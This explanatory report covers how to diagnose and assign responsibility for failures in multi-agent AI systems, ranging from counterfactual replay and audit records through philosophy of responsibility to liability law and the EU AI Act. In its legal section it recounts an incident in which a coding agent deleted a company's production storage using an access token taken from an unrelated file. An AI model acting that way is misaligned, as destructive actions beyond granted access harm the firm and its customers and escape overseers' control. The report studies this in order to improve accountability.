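Visible reasoning can also leave out something that affected the choice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers put an identically worded wrong claim in a model's context, either as the model's own earlier thought or as a message from a user, a tool or the model's memory. Models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it did not appear as their own thought. An investigator with a single transcript would see only one source for the claim and could not tell that another source would have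 changed the response. This is indirect evidence about written reasoning, because the experiment measured when models correct an error, not whether the reasons they give are true.

In a team, an investigator can usually read the messages between agents. But the Analyst might report only that it ranked the suppliers by price, not why it ignored delivery. Its reasons can be as hidden as a single agent's, and the investigator may now want to know the reasons of three agents. A handoff test doesn't require interpreting any agent's reasoning. The manager could add the punctual supplier to the shortlist and see whether the Analyst's ranking changes.

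### Running the failure again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about why an agent failed should rest on an experiment in which an investigator restores the run to an earlier point, changes only the supposed cause, and lets the same agent continue. An investigator who only reads the finished transcript can't tell a cause from something that happened alongside it. Liao and colleagues' method does not meet this standard, because a model judges what a repair would have done without anyone carrying it out.

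Canale and Soulis built a test in which the repair has to work. Their agents handled refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop, and the researchers collected 62 runs that failed consistently. A diagnosing model read each failed run, chose a step and proposed one replacement action. A program restored the shop to its state before that step and carried out the new action, and the original agent then continued to the end. The program did this five times for each diagnosis. It also replayed the agent's original action five times from the same step as a control. The score for replacing the action at step $t$ with $a'$ was

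$$\text{success rate with } a' \;-\; \text{success rate with the original action}.$$

The control matters because a failed agent may succeed on a second try without help. When the program restarted runs from randomly chosen steps and changed nothing, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. Of the 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points over the control, but no two models differed by a statistically significant amount.

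In one failed run, the agent did not send a customer a correct email about compensation for late deliveries. Seven models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once in five for the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes in five when the refund stayed the same. Acting on a diagnosis that is only one step away from an effective repair can therefore make the result worse.

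Models that agreed with the others about the decisive step were not always the best at fixing it. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87 percent of the runs, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth for repairs. The repair score is also limited, because an action can save a run without correcting what first went wrong. For example, if the Buyer had held the payment, the firm would have avoided the loss, but the Scout would have kept leaving out expensive suppliers.

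Explaining a failure afterwards also differs from preventing it. Canale and Soulis had some models watch the same runs live, with one chance to replace an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished runs and by 30.6 when it supervised them live. During live supervision, it often stepped in early to make the agent read something, and the agent could still make the mistake later. Three other models showed no significant difference between the two tasks.

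Replay is uncertain because language models usually generate text partly at random. Even with the randomness set to zero, a model on a developer's servers can give different answers to the same request. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this to rounding in the model's arithmetic, which can change with the number of requests the computer handles at once.

Both definitions of the decisive step therefore need probabilities. Correcting a step may raise the chance of success without guaranteeing it, and a few replays give only a rough estimate of that chance. If a correction works half the time, there is about a 19 percent chance that it will succeed no more than once in five replays. The point of no return is even harder to establish. If the agent always has some small chance of noticing its mistake, no step makes failure certain, so an investigator has to decide how unlikely recovery must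 be for a step to count.

Restoring the earlier state can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one. When tools failed 5 percent of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original continuation. When tools failed 20 percent of the time, 20 runs differed. The saved copies were exact except that they left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed all the differences.

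Five restored copies of each state always matched, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. The test used no language model, and the differences never changed the final result. It shows that a replay can differ unnoticed from the original run, but not how often this leads to a wrong diagnosis. More replays would not necessarily help, because averaging reduces random noise but generally cannot remove a systematic shift (*Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, 2026).

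Rerunning the Buyer's step for a real purchase would send a second payment, unless the firm replaced the bank with a simulation. The firm would also have to reconstruct the suppliers' offers as they stood on the day of the purchase.

### A record made for attribution

Du and Chen propose a record that people could use even when they have reasons to dispute it, such as after an accident involving several companies' machines. In their system, Audita, each message between agents contains:

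- the name of its author;
- its content;
- references to the earlier messages it acts on;
- the change in the world or the work that it is meant to bring about;
- a digital signature that shows who sent it.

Audita also keeps receipts for delivered messages and seals the record at regular intervals, so nobody can alter or remove an entry without leaving evidence. A separate register lists each agent's duties. In the supplier example, the Buyer's payment would refer to the Analyst's ranking, the ranking would refer to the Scout's shortlist, and the register would show whether anyone had to check the delivery date. The findings of Chen and colleagues are a reason to also store the exact text each agent read.

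Audita uses this record to report four things about each agent: which duties it had, whether it breached them, whether its conduct affected the outcome, and how much harm resulted. If the Buyer had been ordered to pay without checking, Audita would report that it was a cause of the loss but breached no duty. An agent can also breach a duty without affecting the outcome. Du and Chen offer these findings as evidence for people who have to judge moral or legal blame, not as a substitute for that judgment.

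Duties changed the results considerably in Du and Chen's tests. In one set, a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school mathematics problems. Between 95 and 98 percent of the failures had a joint cause: a solver made an error, and the aggregator let it through despite having a duty that, if met, would have prevented the failure. A method that can identify only one culprit would miss either the solver or the aggregator. In another test, Du and Chen kept the causes of each incident the same and changed only the standard of duty, which changed who was culpable in 69.8 percent of the incidents.

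They also created 300 simulated accidents for which no agent was responsible. Audita attributed none of them to an agent, but language-model judges selected one every time, even when their instructions allowed "none" as an answer. A manager who asks a model which agent caused a failure should therefore consider that none may have.

On the mathematics failures, a language-model judge's error was more than three times Audita's. But Du and Chen calculated the correct answers from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies, so the comparison can show that Audita applies the theory accurately, but not that the theory divides responsibility correctly. On Who&When, whose runs nobody can replay from the logs, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8 percent of cases, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 percent for ordinary judges.

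The record is complete only if the agents influence each other solely through messages it captures. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed part of the responsibility but did not assign any of it wrongly. Agents can also affect each other without sending messages, as Anthropic's sellers did when they matched prices by reading public listings. A signature proves who sent a message, provided nobody has stolen the sender's key, but not that the message is true.

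Audita's exact replays also require fixed versions of the models and tools, fixed random choices and a computer that handles one replay at a time. A firm can arrange this if it runs open-weight models itself, but usually not if it uses a model on a developer's servers. It would then have to repeat each replay many times and report how confident it is that the change made a difference.

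## What it means for an agent, a group or a person to be responsible

A complete record of the purchase could show that the Buyer's payment caused the loss without settling whether anyone deserves blame. People use "responsible" to mean at least four things, and each could apply to a different party.

Suppose a clerk normally reviews the firm's urgent orders but was in hospital that day. An engineer had written the agents' roles in a hurry and left out the Friday deadline, though the manager had stressed it. The Buyer helped to cause the loss by paying. The clerk had the task of preventing it but is not to blame for being ill. The engineer deserves blame for the omission. The head of purchasing did nothing wrong but still owes the manager an explanation, because the head answers for the department's work.

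These four kinds of responsibility need to be kept apart because an argument that nobody deserves blame does not rule out the other three. Somebody can still owe an explanation, and the firm can still assign somebody to check the next order. Collins similarly distinguishes causal, moral and prospective responsibility in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher and former programmer Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. With an ordinary machine, he writes, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. If it works as described, the operator answers for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer does. His argument that learning machines break this arrangement has three premises and a conclusion:

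1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. People often cannot supervise such machines, and society will not give them up.
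4. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody is responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had altered its own settings since the sale.

Critics of the control premise can accept that responsibility requires control but deny that it requires control over the particular act. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, though he treats this as a separate question. He also dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts work well does not rule out an error. But carelessness requires only knowledge of a risk. If the engineer knew that one purchase in ten arrived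 late, they could be to blame for running the system on an urgent order, even without knowing which purchases would be late. Other philosophers defend forms of responsibility that do not require personal fault. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) cites Goetze's "moral entanglement", a kind of vicarious responsibility for what an autonomous system does.

The claim that makers and operators lose control fits some systems better than others. Matthias was writing about machines that learn while they operate. The model behind a present-day agent has usually finished its training, and the changes during a job are mostly to the text in its context, which a firm can store and read. The firm can also limit the agent's tools. People therefore keep some control, but only part of it, because the agent's behaviour remains hard to predict.

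Whether people can supervise depends on the case. Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist, where requiring an expert to check each result would defeat the purpose. In Design B, by contrast, a person could have read the Analyst's ranking in a minute. Matthias also counts supervision as impossible when it is uneconomic, but a firm that removes a check to save money has chosen to give up control and can be held responsible for that choice.

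Some philosophers accept that nobody is responsible in such cases but deny that this is a serious problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga class Königs among these "deflationists", who think existing institutions can handle what remains. Matthias himself gives an example in which the lack of a responsible person is harmless. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Society spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance, but Matthias thinks learning machines will make these cases too common for that to be enough.

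Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore rules. This answer is more about power than prediction, and it assumes that some identifiable people could do better. A true gap is most plausible when the developer, the firm and the user all took reasonable care and the agent still did something none of them could have expected. The late part doesn't meet that description, because the engineer knew about the deadline.

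### Too many people with a share

The political scientist Dennis Thompson (1980) described a different difficulty, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. This problem can arise without any machine, because many people each have a little control, whereas Matthias's can arise with one machine and a single operator who lacked control.

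Thompson prefers to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly. An official can offer an excuse on either point, and an inquiry can test it. Thompson argues that the usual approaches, which hold either the person at the top or everybody responsible, distort the idea of responsibility.

Using three agents instead of one does not by itself increase the number of people involved. If a single engineer wrote all three roles, one person can be questioned about them. If three departments each wrote a role, each can truthfully say that its own instructions were reasonable and that the fault lay in how the three sets of instructions fitted together. A single agent can also involve many people, since different people may have trained the model, written its instructions and approved its tools.

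### Three agents vote on a release

Groups can also reach decisions that their members reject. Suppose three agents must decide whether to release a program, and the firm's rule is to release it only if it works and is secure. Each agent gives an honest and consistent opinion.

| | Does it work? | Is it secure? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
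| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the agents accepts each condition, yet a majority rejects the release. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the firm counts votes on the release, it does not release the program, even though the group has in effect found that the program works and is secure. If the firm instead counts votes on the conditions and applies its rule, it releases the program against the judgment of two of the three agents.

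In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) gives a starker version with three judges and three conditions, all of which must hold for the defendant to lose. Each judge rejects a different condition, so all three think the defendant should win. But two of the three judges accept each condition, so the court finds against the defendant. Adding "Is it legal?" to the table could likewise lead the group to release a program that no member wanted to release.

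The philosopher Philip Pettit concludes that no member is responsible in such a case, since all of them opposed the result. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call this a problem of "no hands", in contrast to Thompson's "many hands", and think Pettit reaches his conclusion too quickly. In their later *Voids or Fragmentation*, they point out that a member could have voted against a condition it believed to be met. With majorities of two to one, a single changed vote would have blocked the decision. They consider such strategic voting a reasonable option, so they do not excuse the members.

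That reply is weaker for the three agents. The firm asks an agent about security to get an honest answer, and an agent that called a secure program insecure to stop a release would make every later report less useful. It makes more sense to question whoever adopted the counting rule and did not let any agent or person object to the final result.

### Treating the group as an agent

List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) offers another answer, which is to hold the group itself responsible. List starts by defining an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of what it represents. By this definition, even a thermostat is an agent, and so is a firm. As the voting example shows, a firm's judgments can differ from those of its members because they depend on its procedures as well as its members' opinions.

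List then argues that group agents are real. Social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. If we must ascribe a property to something to explain what it does, we have good reason, at least provisionally, to accept that it has that property. A critic could reply, as the philosopher Anthony Quinton argued, that talk of a group's beliefs and goals is only shorthand for facts about its members.

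According to List, an agent can be blamed only if it can make moral judgments and act on them, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and controls its choices. A company can meet these conditions if it has procedures for raising moral concerns and acting on them. List suggests that the law should require powerful organisations to show that they have such procedures before they may operate.

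List's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but no individual was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List does not base the company's responsibility on the assumption that somebody must be to blame for every harm. When a crowd stampedes because of an unforeseeable accident, he says, there may be no wrongdoing and nobody to blame.

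In an October 2026 interview in *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), List discussed AI swarms. He called groups such as the Catholic Church and the corporation the first artificial agents, and said the long debate about them offers a template for AI, though not all of it will carry over. To count as a group agent, a collection of AI agents would have to be suitably organised, like a company rather than a crowd. Asked whether recent incidents were early signs of group agency, he said he found them frightening for society and fascinating to study, then discussed the benefits of pooling judgments. In one study of multiple-choice exams, an imaginary student who always gave the class's most common answer did much better than the average real student.

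Pooling can make a group more accurate without making it an agent, since the imaginary student has no goals. By List's definition, a swarm with a shared plan and a lead that revises it is more plausibly an agent than a set of separate answers and a vote count. The moral condition is harder to meet. In the sepsis experiment, the ordinary team often finished without any agent looking at how the whole program affected patients, so the team had no reliable way to judge the result morally.

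One objection to blaming the group is that it excuses the people behind it. List replies that group responsibility comes on top of individual responsibility. Managers may be responsible for carrying out the group's decisions, directors and owners for authorising them, and founders for designing the organisation. But the objection is stronger for a swarm than for a company. A court can take a company's assets, and List asks what the equivalent would be for AI. If a swarm owns nothing, its developers and users lose nothing when the swarm is blamed, so they have little reason to build a safer one.

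### What must be true for one party to answer

Several mathematical results concern how a group's decision rules distribute responsibility. Braham and van Hees consider a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if their action helped to cause it and they had another action available that was less likely to do so.

Under the NESS test, an action is a cause of an outcome if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for that outcome. If five agents all vote for a release that needs three votes, no single vote changes the result. Each vote still passes the test, because it belongs to a set of three votes that is enough for the release, and the other two would not be enough alone.

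The second requirement compares probabilities. Let $q_i(A \mid s)$ be the chance, given what person $i$ believes about the others, that choosing $s$ will not make $i$ a cause of feature $A$. Having chosen $s$, the person could have done better if some alternative $s'$ satisfies

$$q_i(A \mid s') > q_i(A \mid s).$$

There can then be a void, which is a feature of the outcome for which nobody is responsible. Responsibility can also be fragmented, with different people responsible for different features of the same outcome. In Braham and van Hees's example, a committee splits evenly between three candidates, and the chair's vote gives the job to Ben, a theorist. Members who voted for Alice, also a theorist, share responsibility for choosing a theorist but not for choosing a man. Those who voted for Charlie, who works in another field, share responsibility for choosing a man but not for choosing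 a theorist.

Braham and van Hees prove that if a decision procedure with at least three possible outcomes can never produce a void or fragmentation, it has a dictator, meaning someone who can force any outcome whatever the others do. They conclude that institutions should usually accept fragmentation, because a void lets careless managers escape responsibility. The theorem does not cover the yes-or-no vote on the release, which has only two outcomes. It shows that without a dictator some combination of choices leads to a void or fragmentation, but not how often this happens.

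*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses a stricter test. Under this test, an agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point before it happened, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what the others did. Responsibility is diffused when two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome in this sense. The paper considers agents that act one at a time and know all earlier actions.

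Their main theorem is that any such procedure without diffusion is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the decision unfolds, it reaches a point where one agent can force any of the possible results. With only two agents, one of them has that power from the start.

The converse is false, as their example of the US Constitution shows. Suppose Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. In this simplified model, Congress is a dictator at the outset because it can either reject the bill or pass it and override any veto. But the President could also have saved the bill by signing it, so both are responsible for its failure. Giving one agent the final say is therefore not enough to prevent diffusion if another agent could have settled the matter earlier.

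A secret majority vote avoids both diffusion and dictatorship. But with three voters, none can guarantee the result alone, so under this test nobody is responsible for it.

### Why the order matters

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) studies procedures in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order. In one example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in matching costumes. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume, but they arrive in three different colours, and the judges disqualify them.

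| Order of choosing | Who could have guaranteed a match |
|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

If all three choose at once, there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so responsibility is diffuse. If she chooses last, she can match either man, so she alone is responsible for the failure.

In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both agree. Changing who decides first does not ensure that someone is responsible for an execution. If the board refuses first, the governor can no longer prevent the execution. The board could not have guaranteed clemency either, since the governor might have refused. By this test, nobody is responsible, although the board's refusal made the execution certain. Many people would take this as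 a reason to reject the test. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge another sense of responsibility, in which a party is responsible for whatever its action guarantees.

The test rests on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. These papers credit the principle to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, but List notes that Frankfurt argued against it. If Frankfurt was right, the theorems still show who could have prevented an outcome, but not who is morally responsible for it.

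Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, fill some responsibility gaps by asking who could have prevented them. Two factories each hold enough poison to kill the fish in a river, and factory A acts first. If A dumps its poison, the fish die, and neither factory could have guaranteed their survival. But if A had held back, B would have had the decision and been responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A "second-order responsible". In an everyday example, a conference chair who assigns nobody to review a paper is responsible for the fact that no reviewer can be held to account. An engineer who gives no agent the job of checking delivery dates is responsible in much the same way.

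These results show that a firm can easily identify who failed to prevent a late purchase if it gives the Buyer the final say, so that no other agent could have prevented it. If the Analyst can also hold the payment, responsibility becomes diffuse in Naumov and Tao's sense, but the firm has a second chance to catch the mistake. A firm that cares more about avoiding losses than assigning blame may reasonably prefer the second arrangement. The theorems assume that later agents know what earlier ones did, but the Analyst in design B did not know which suppliers the Scout had left out.

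Formal diffusion also differs from the neglected tests and repairs that Srinivasan and colleagues measured in teams of coders. Naumov and Tao look only at what the rules allow agents to prevent. Two reviewers who can each block a release create formal diffusion even if both do their jobs perfectly. Conversely, an agent with sole power to stop a release may still ignore a problem.

### A claimed impossibility theorem

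In April 2026 Tibebu and Shemtaga announced a broader result, that no satisfactory way of assigning responsibility exists once AI agents become autonomous enough. They consider groups of people and AI agents, and divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. They require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability.** Only those whose actions affected the outcome receive a share.
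- **Foreseeability Bound.** Nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given their action and what they knew.
- **Non-Vacuity.** At least one share reaches some minimum size.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies when people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. For each AI agent in a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two scores between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let $\Lambda$ be the lowest product and $C$ the number of members in the smallest loop. They argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of this loop, and that none of these members can foresee such an outcome with a probability above $1-\Lambda$. The shares then total at most

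$$C(1-\Lambda),$$

which is less than 1 whenever $\Lambda > 1 - 1/C$. In a loop of three with $\Lambda = 0.7$, each share is at most 0.3 and the total at most 0.9, so a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Non-Vacuity plays no part in the contradiction. Design B has no loop, so by this account its responsibility can always be assigned.

The Foreseeability Bound is the easiest axiom to reject. Suppose one person, with no AI involved, knowingly runs a machine that has a 10 percent chance of injuring a bystander, and a bystander is injured. The bound limits that person's share to 0.1, but Completeness requires the shares to total 1, and nobody else caused the injury. The axioms therefore conflict even without autonomy or a loop. Most people would hold the person fully to blame, because a 10 percent chance of harm does not reduce the blame for a reckless act to a tenth.

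The same example undermines the claim that acceptable shares always exist below the threshold. The proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, but here they add up to 0.1. The argument that high autonomy makes outcomes hard to foresee is also flawed. Tibebu and Shemtaga limit how much information one member has about the others, then treat this as a limit on the probability the member can assign to the outcome. But if an outcome happens 95 times in 100, anyone can expect it with 95 percent probability without knowing anything about the other members.

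A critic could also reject Completeness. Some harm is nobody's fault, as in List's stampede and Matthias's Mars vehicle, and two people who could each have prevented a harm may both be fully responsible for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that requiring a lower total only moves the threshold. They also concede that the impossibility disappears if Attributability applies to the group as a whole instead of to each member, as a defender of group responsibility might want. They ran tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups to check that the formulas behave as derived, and do not present the results as evidence about real systems.

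The paper is right that feedback between people and agents can make individual contributions hard to separate, but it does not prove that greater autonomy makes accountability impossible.

### Can an AI agent deserve blame?

The formal results identify an agent that could have prevented an outcome, but if that agent is software, blaming it may make no sense. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. If a single agent had complete control over a purchase, it would be clear which agent decided, but Matthias's question about people's responsibility would remain open.

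List's three conditions provide the strongest case for blaming an AI agent, because they do not mention biology, and he sees no reason in principle why a future robot could not meet them. An AI agent can already produce moral judgments and refuse a task because of them. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite Floridi and Sanders, who proposed treating artificial agents as moral agents at a suitable level of description. Tibebu and Shemtaga also cite a study by Noh in which ordinary people attributed moral agency to AI while denying that it was conscious.

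Even on this view, few agents in design B are candidates for responsibility. The Analyst lacked the information to choose well, and the Buyer lacked control if it had to pay the top-ranked supplier. The Scout had read the offers, but in this version nobody had told it about the deadline. People in the same positions would have a good excuse, so the agents do too.

Opponents doubt that an agent meets the moral condition. Producing a moral judgment and acting in line with it may show only that training shaped the output. Matthias, following the philosopher Peter Strawson, also connects responsibility with resentment, gratitude and praise, which may be out of place towards a program. A defender can answer the point about training by saying that upbringing shapes people's judgments too. The two sides then disagree about whether blame requires understanding or experience, or only the right pattern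 of behaviour, and tests of behaviour alone cannot settle that.

Blame also has a practical purpose. According to Braham and van Hees, holding someone responsible marks them as a legitimate target for good or bad treatment, as a signal to keep or change their conduct. After the late purchase, it is unclear what would receive that signal, because the Scout's run has ended and a new copy starts without its context. The firm can change the instructions, or the developer can retrain the model, but people make those repairs. An agent with lasting memory and something to lose would be a better candidate for blame.

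Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, tried to avoid the question of machine minds by proposing criteria for purely legal responsibility, and suggested that "quasi-responsibility" might also help. A legal system could adopt such a status without deciding whether a machine can deserve resentment, but it would still have to decide who pays when the machine cannot.

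## Who answers in law and inside organisations

An AI agent owns nothing that a court could order it to hand over, so anyone who wants compensation for the late part has to claim against people or companies. Suppose the firm needed the part to repair a customer's packing line and had promised to finish by Monday. The line stood idle for an extra week, which cost the customer $40,000. Five kinds of party may have contributed to the purchase:

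- the developer that trained the language model;
- the maker of the agent software (the harness);
- the providers of tools, such as a supplier directory or a bank;
- the deploying firm, which chose the task, wrote the instructions and granted the permissions;
- the user who made the request, in this case the manager.

### Several companies behind one agent

Even a single agent can involve all of them. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how PocketOS, a software platform for car rental companies, lost its production database and backups in April 2026. PocketOS was using Cursor's coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, the agent found that its credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider, using an access token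 it found in a file unrelated to the task. Thirty hours later, the founder was still working to restore service.

One agent made the decision, but four companies had chances to prevent the loss. Anthropic could have trained the model to ask first, Cursor could have blocked the command, Railway could have made deletion harder, and PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. The rental companies also lost service but had no such chance. According to the consulting firm Bain, a company that deploys such a system does not control when its parts change. If a tool provider updates its tool without notice, the deploying company inherits any new weakness.

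When one firm runs one agent, an outsider can start with that firm, which chose its suppliers, has contracts with them and can keep a single trace of the run. Suppose instead that the Scout belongs to a market-data company, the Analyst to the firm and the Buyer to a payment company. The customer has a contract only with the firm. Each company holds its own agent's trace and may have commercial reasons to keep it private. The payment company can truthfully say that it paid the supplier at the top of the ranking. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that interacting agents worsen the problem of many hands, because managing the risks requires information about the whole group that no single company can obtain.

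### Claims over the late part

The customer's simplest claim is for breach of contract. The firm promised a working line by Monday, and it generally makes no difference whether an employee, a contractor or a program caused the delay. The firm can then try to recover the money from the companies behind the Scout and the Buyer. Software contracts often cap what the supplier owes, so the firm may bear most of the loss. People who have no contract with anyone involved must rely on other doctrines.

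In a negligence claim, they have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. An engineer who knew about the deadline and left it out of the instructions is an obvious candidate. The claim is harder to make when each company did what it had promised. American courts sometimes use a test named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a party is careless if it omits a precaution with a burden $B$ smaller than the expected harm it would prevent:

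$$B < P \times L,$$

where $P$ is the probability of the harm and $L$ is its size. If one purchase in ten arrives late and costs $40,000, the expected harm is $4,000 per purchase. If the Buyer must pay the top-ranked supplier, both the Scout's shortlist and the Analyst's ranking have to change to prevent the loss. Suppose each change costs $5 per purchase, so that together they would prevent $4,000 of expected harm for $10.

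But neither change prevents anything on its own. If different companies run the two agents, each can argue that its own $5 would have been wasted, given what the other was doing. A court could answer that each company should have expected the other to take care, but it would need evidence of what they knew about each other's work. Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the customer might have no negligence claim against the market-data company.

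Under product liability law, claimants usually have to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive applies to products put on the market after that date and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A court can presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it had to disclose, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. When several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

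These rules would not help the packing-line customer. Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not lost production. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, so a European company that lost its database as PocketOS did would have to rely on its contracts or national law.

Even where the harm is of the right kind, there may be no defective component. According to a World Economic Forum article (2026), agents rarely fail by breaking down. Its example is a financial agent that handles procurement and does harm by perfectly pursuing a flawed measure of success. PocketOS's agent is one reason to doubt the general claim, but the example fits the Analyst well. A ranking by price is not defective if the firm asked for one. A claimant could argue that the whole team was the product and that its defect lay in how the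 parts fitted together. That argument is easier to make if one company assembled the team than if three companies' agents met on a marketplace.

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. If an employee with authority to buy parts chooses badly, the purchase still binds the employer. A purchase can also bind an employer that only led the seller to believe the employee had authority. Software is not a legal person, so courts generally treat it as a tool the firm uses to act. The result for the late part is much the same, and the firm can't cancel the order just because the Buyer misjudged it.

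The doctrine is less helpful when an outsider suffers harm. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and some legal scholars propose extending this rule to AI by analogy. But the rule normally requires a wrong by the employee, and nobody has settled what standard of conduct a program must meet. With agents from several firms, a court would also have to decide whom each one was acting for. The Scout, for example, was searching on the firm's behalf, but the market-data company might have written its instructions.

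### When a defendant blames the machine

Few court decisions deal with agents of the kind described here, but two earlier cases give a clear indication of how courts may rule. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

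*Mobley v. Workday* concerns Workday's software for screening job applications. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let an applicant proceed with discrimination claims on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, but it suggests a way around the difficulty in agency law, because a court can treat the company behind the software as the agent. The market-data company behind the Scout could be treated the same way.

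A California statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out one form of Air Canada's argument. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* still allows evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others. In a letter to the governor published by the University of San Diego (2025), supporters of the bill said it only clarified what even its opponents thought the law should be.

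AB 316 therefore removes a defence without making any new party liable. A company that runs the whole system may have few other defences. If three companies each run an agent, none of them can blame its own agent, but each can still blame the other two companies.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, published by AIhub, give a reason for such rules that also applies outside court. They argue that calling a failure "autonomous behavior" seems to explain it but hides the people who set the system's objectives and permissions. They also claim that whatever looks like a machine's decision is always the product of human choices. This is too strong if it means that somebody chose the particular act, since nobody at PocketOS chose to delete the database. However, people did choose the arrangements that made the deletion possible, and a court can ask whether they chose carefully.

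### Duties under the EU AI Act

Liability law mostly applies after harm has happened, whereas the EU's AI Act imposes duties in advance. Gardhouse and colleagues examine how the Act divides these duties among three roles: providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. For the late purchase, these would roughly be the model's developer, the maker of the agent software and the firm.

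The most demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it falls under certain EU product-safety laws or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Buying machine parts is not in a listed area. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would treat an agent sold for general use as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if those uses remain feasible and foreseeable.

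A firm that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then help with documents and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that the system should not be adapted in this way. None of the high-risk duties apply yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

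The makers of an agent's tools may fall outside all three roles, even though the agent's abilities and risks depend heavily on them. The company that runs the supplier directory, for instance, provides neither the model nor the AI system. To cover such companies, the Act relies mainly on contracts between the providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, may publish voluntary terms for these contracts. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will give companies the information and technical cooperation they need.

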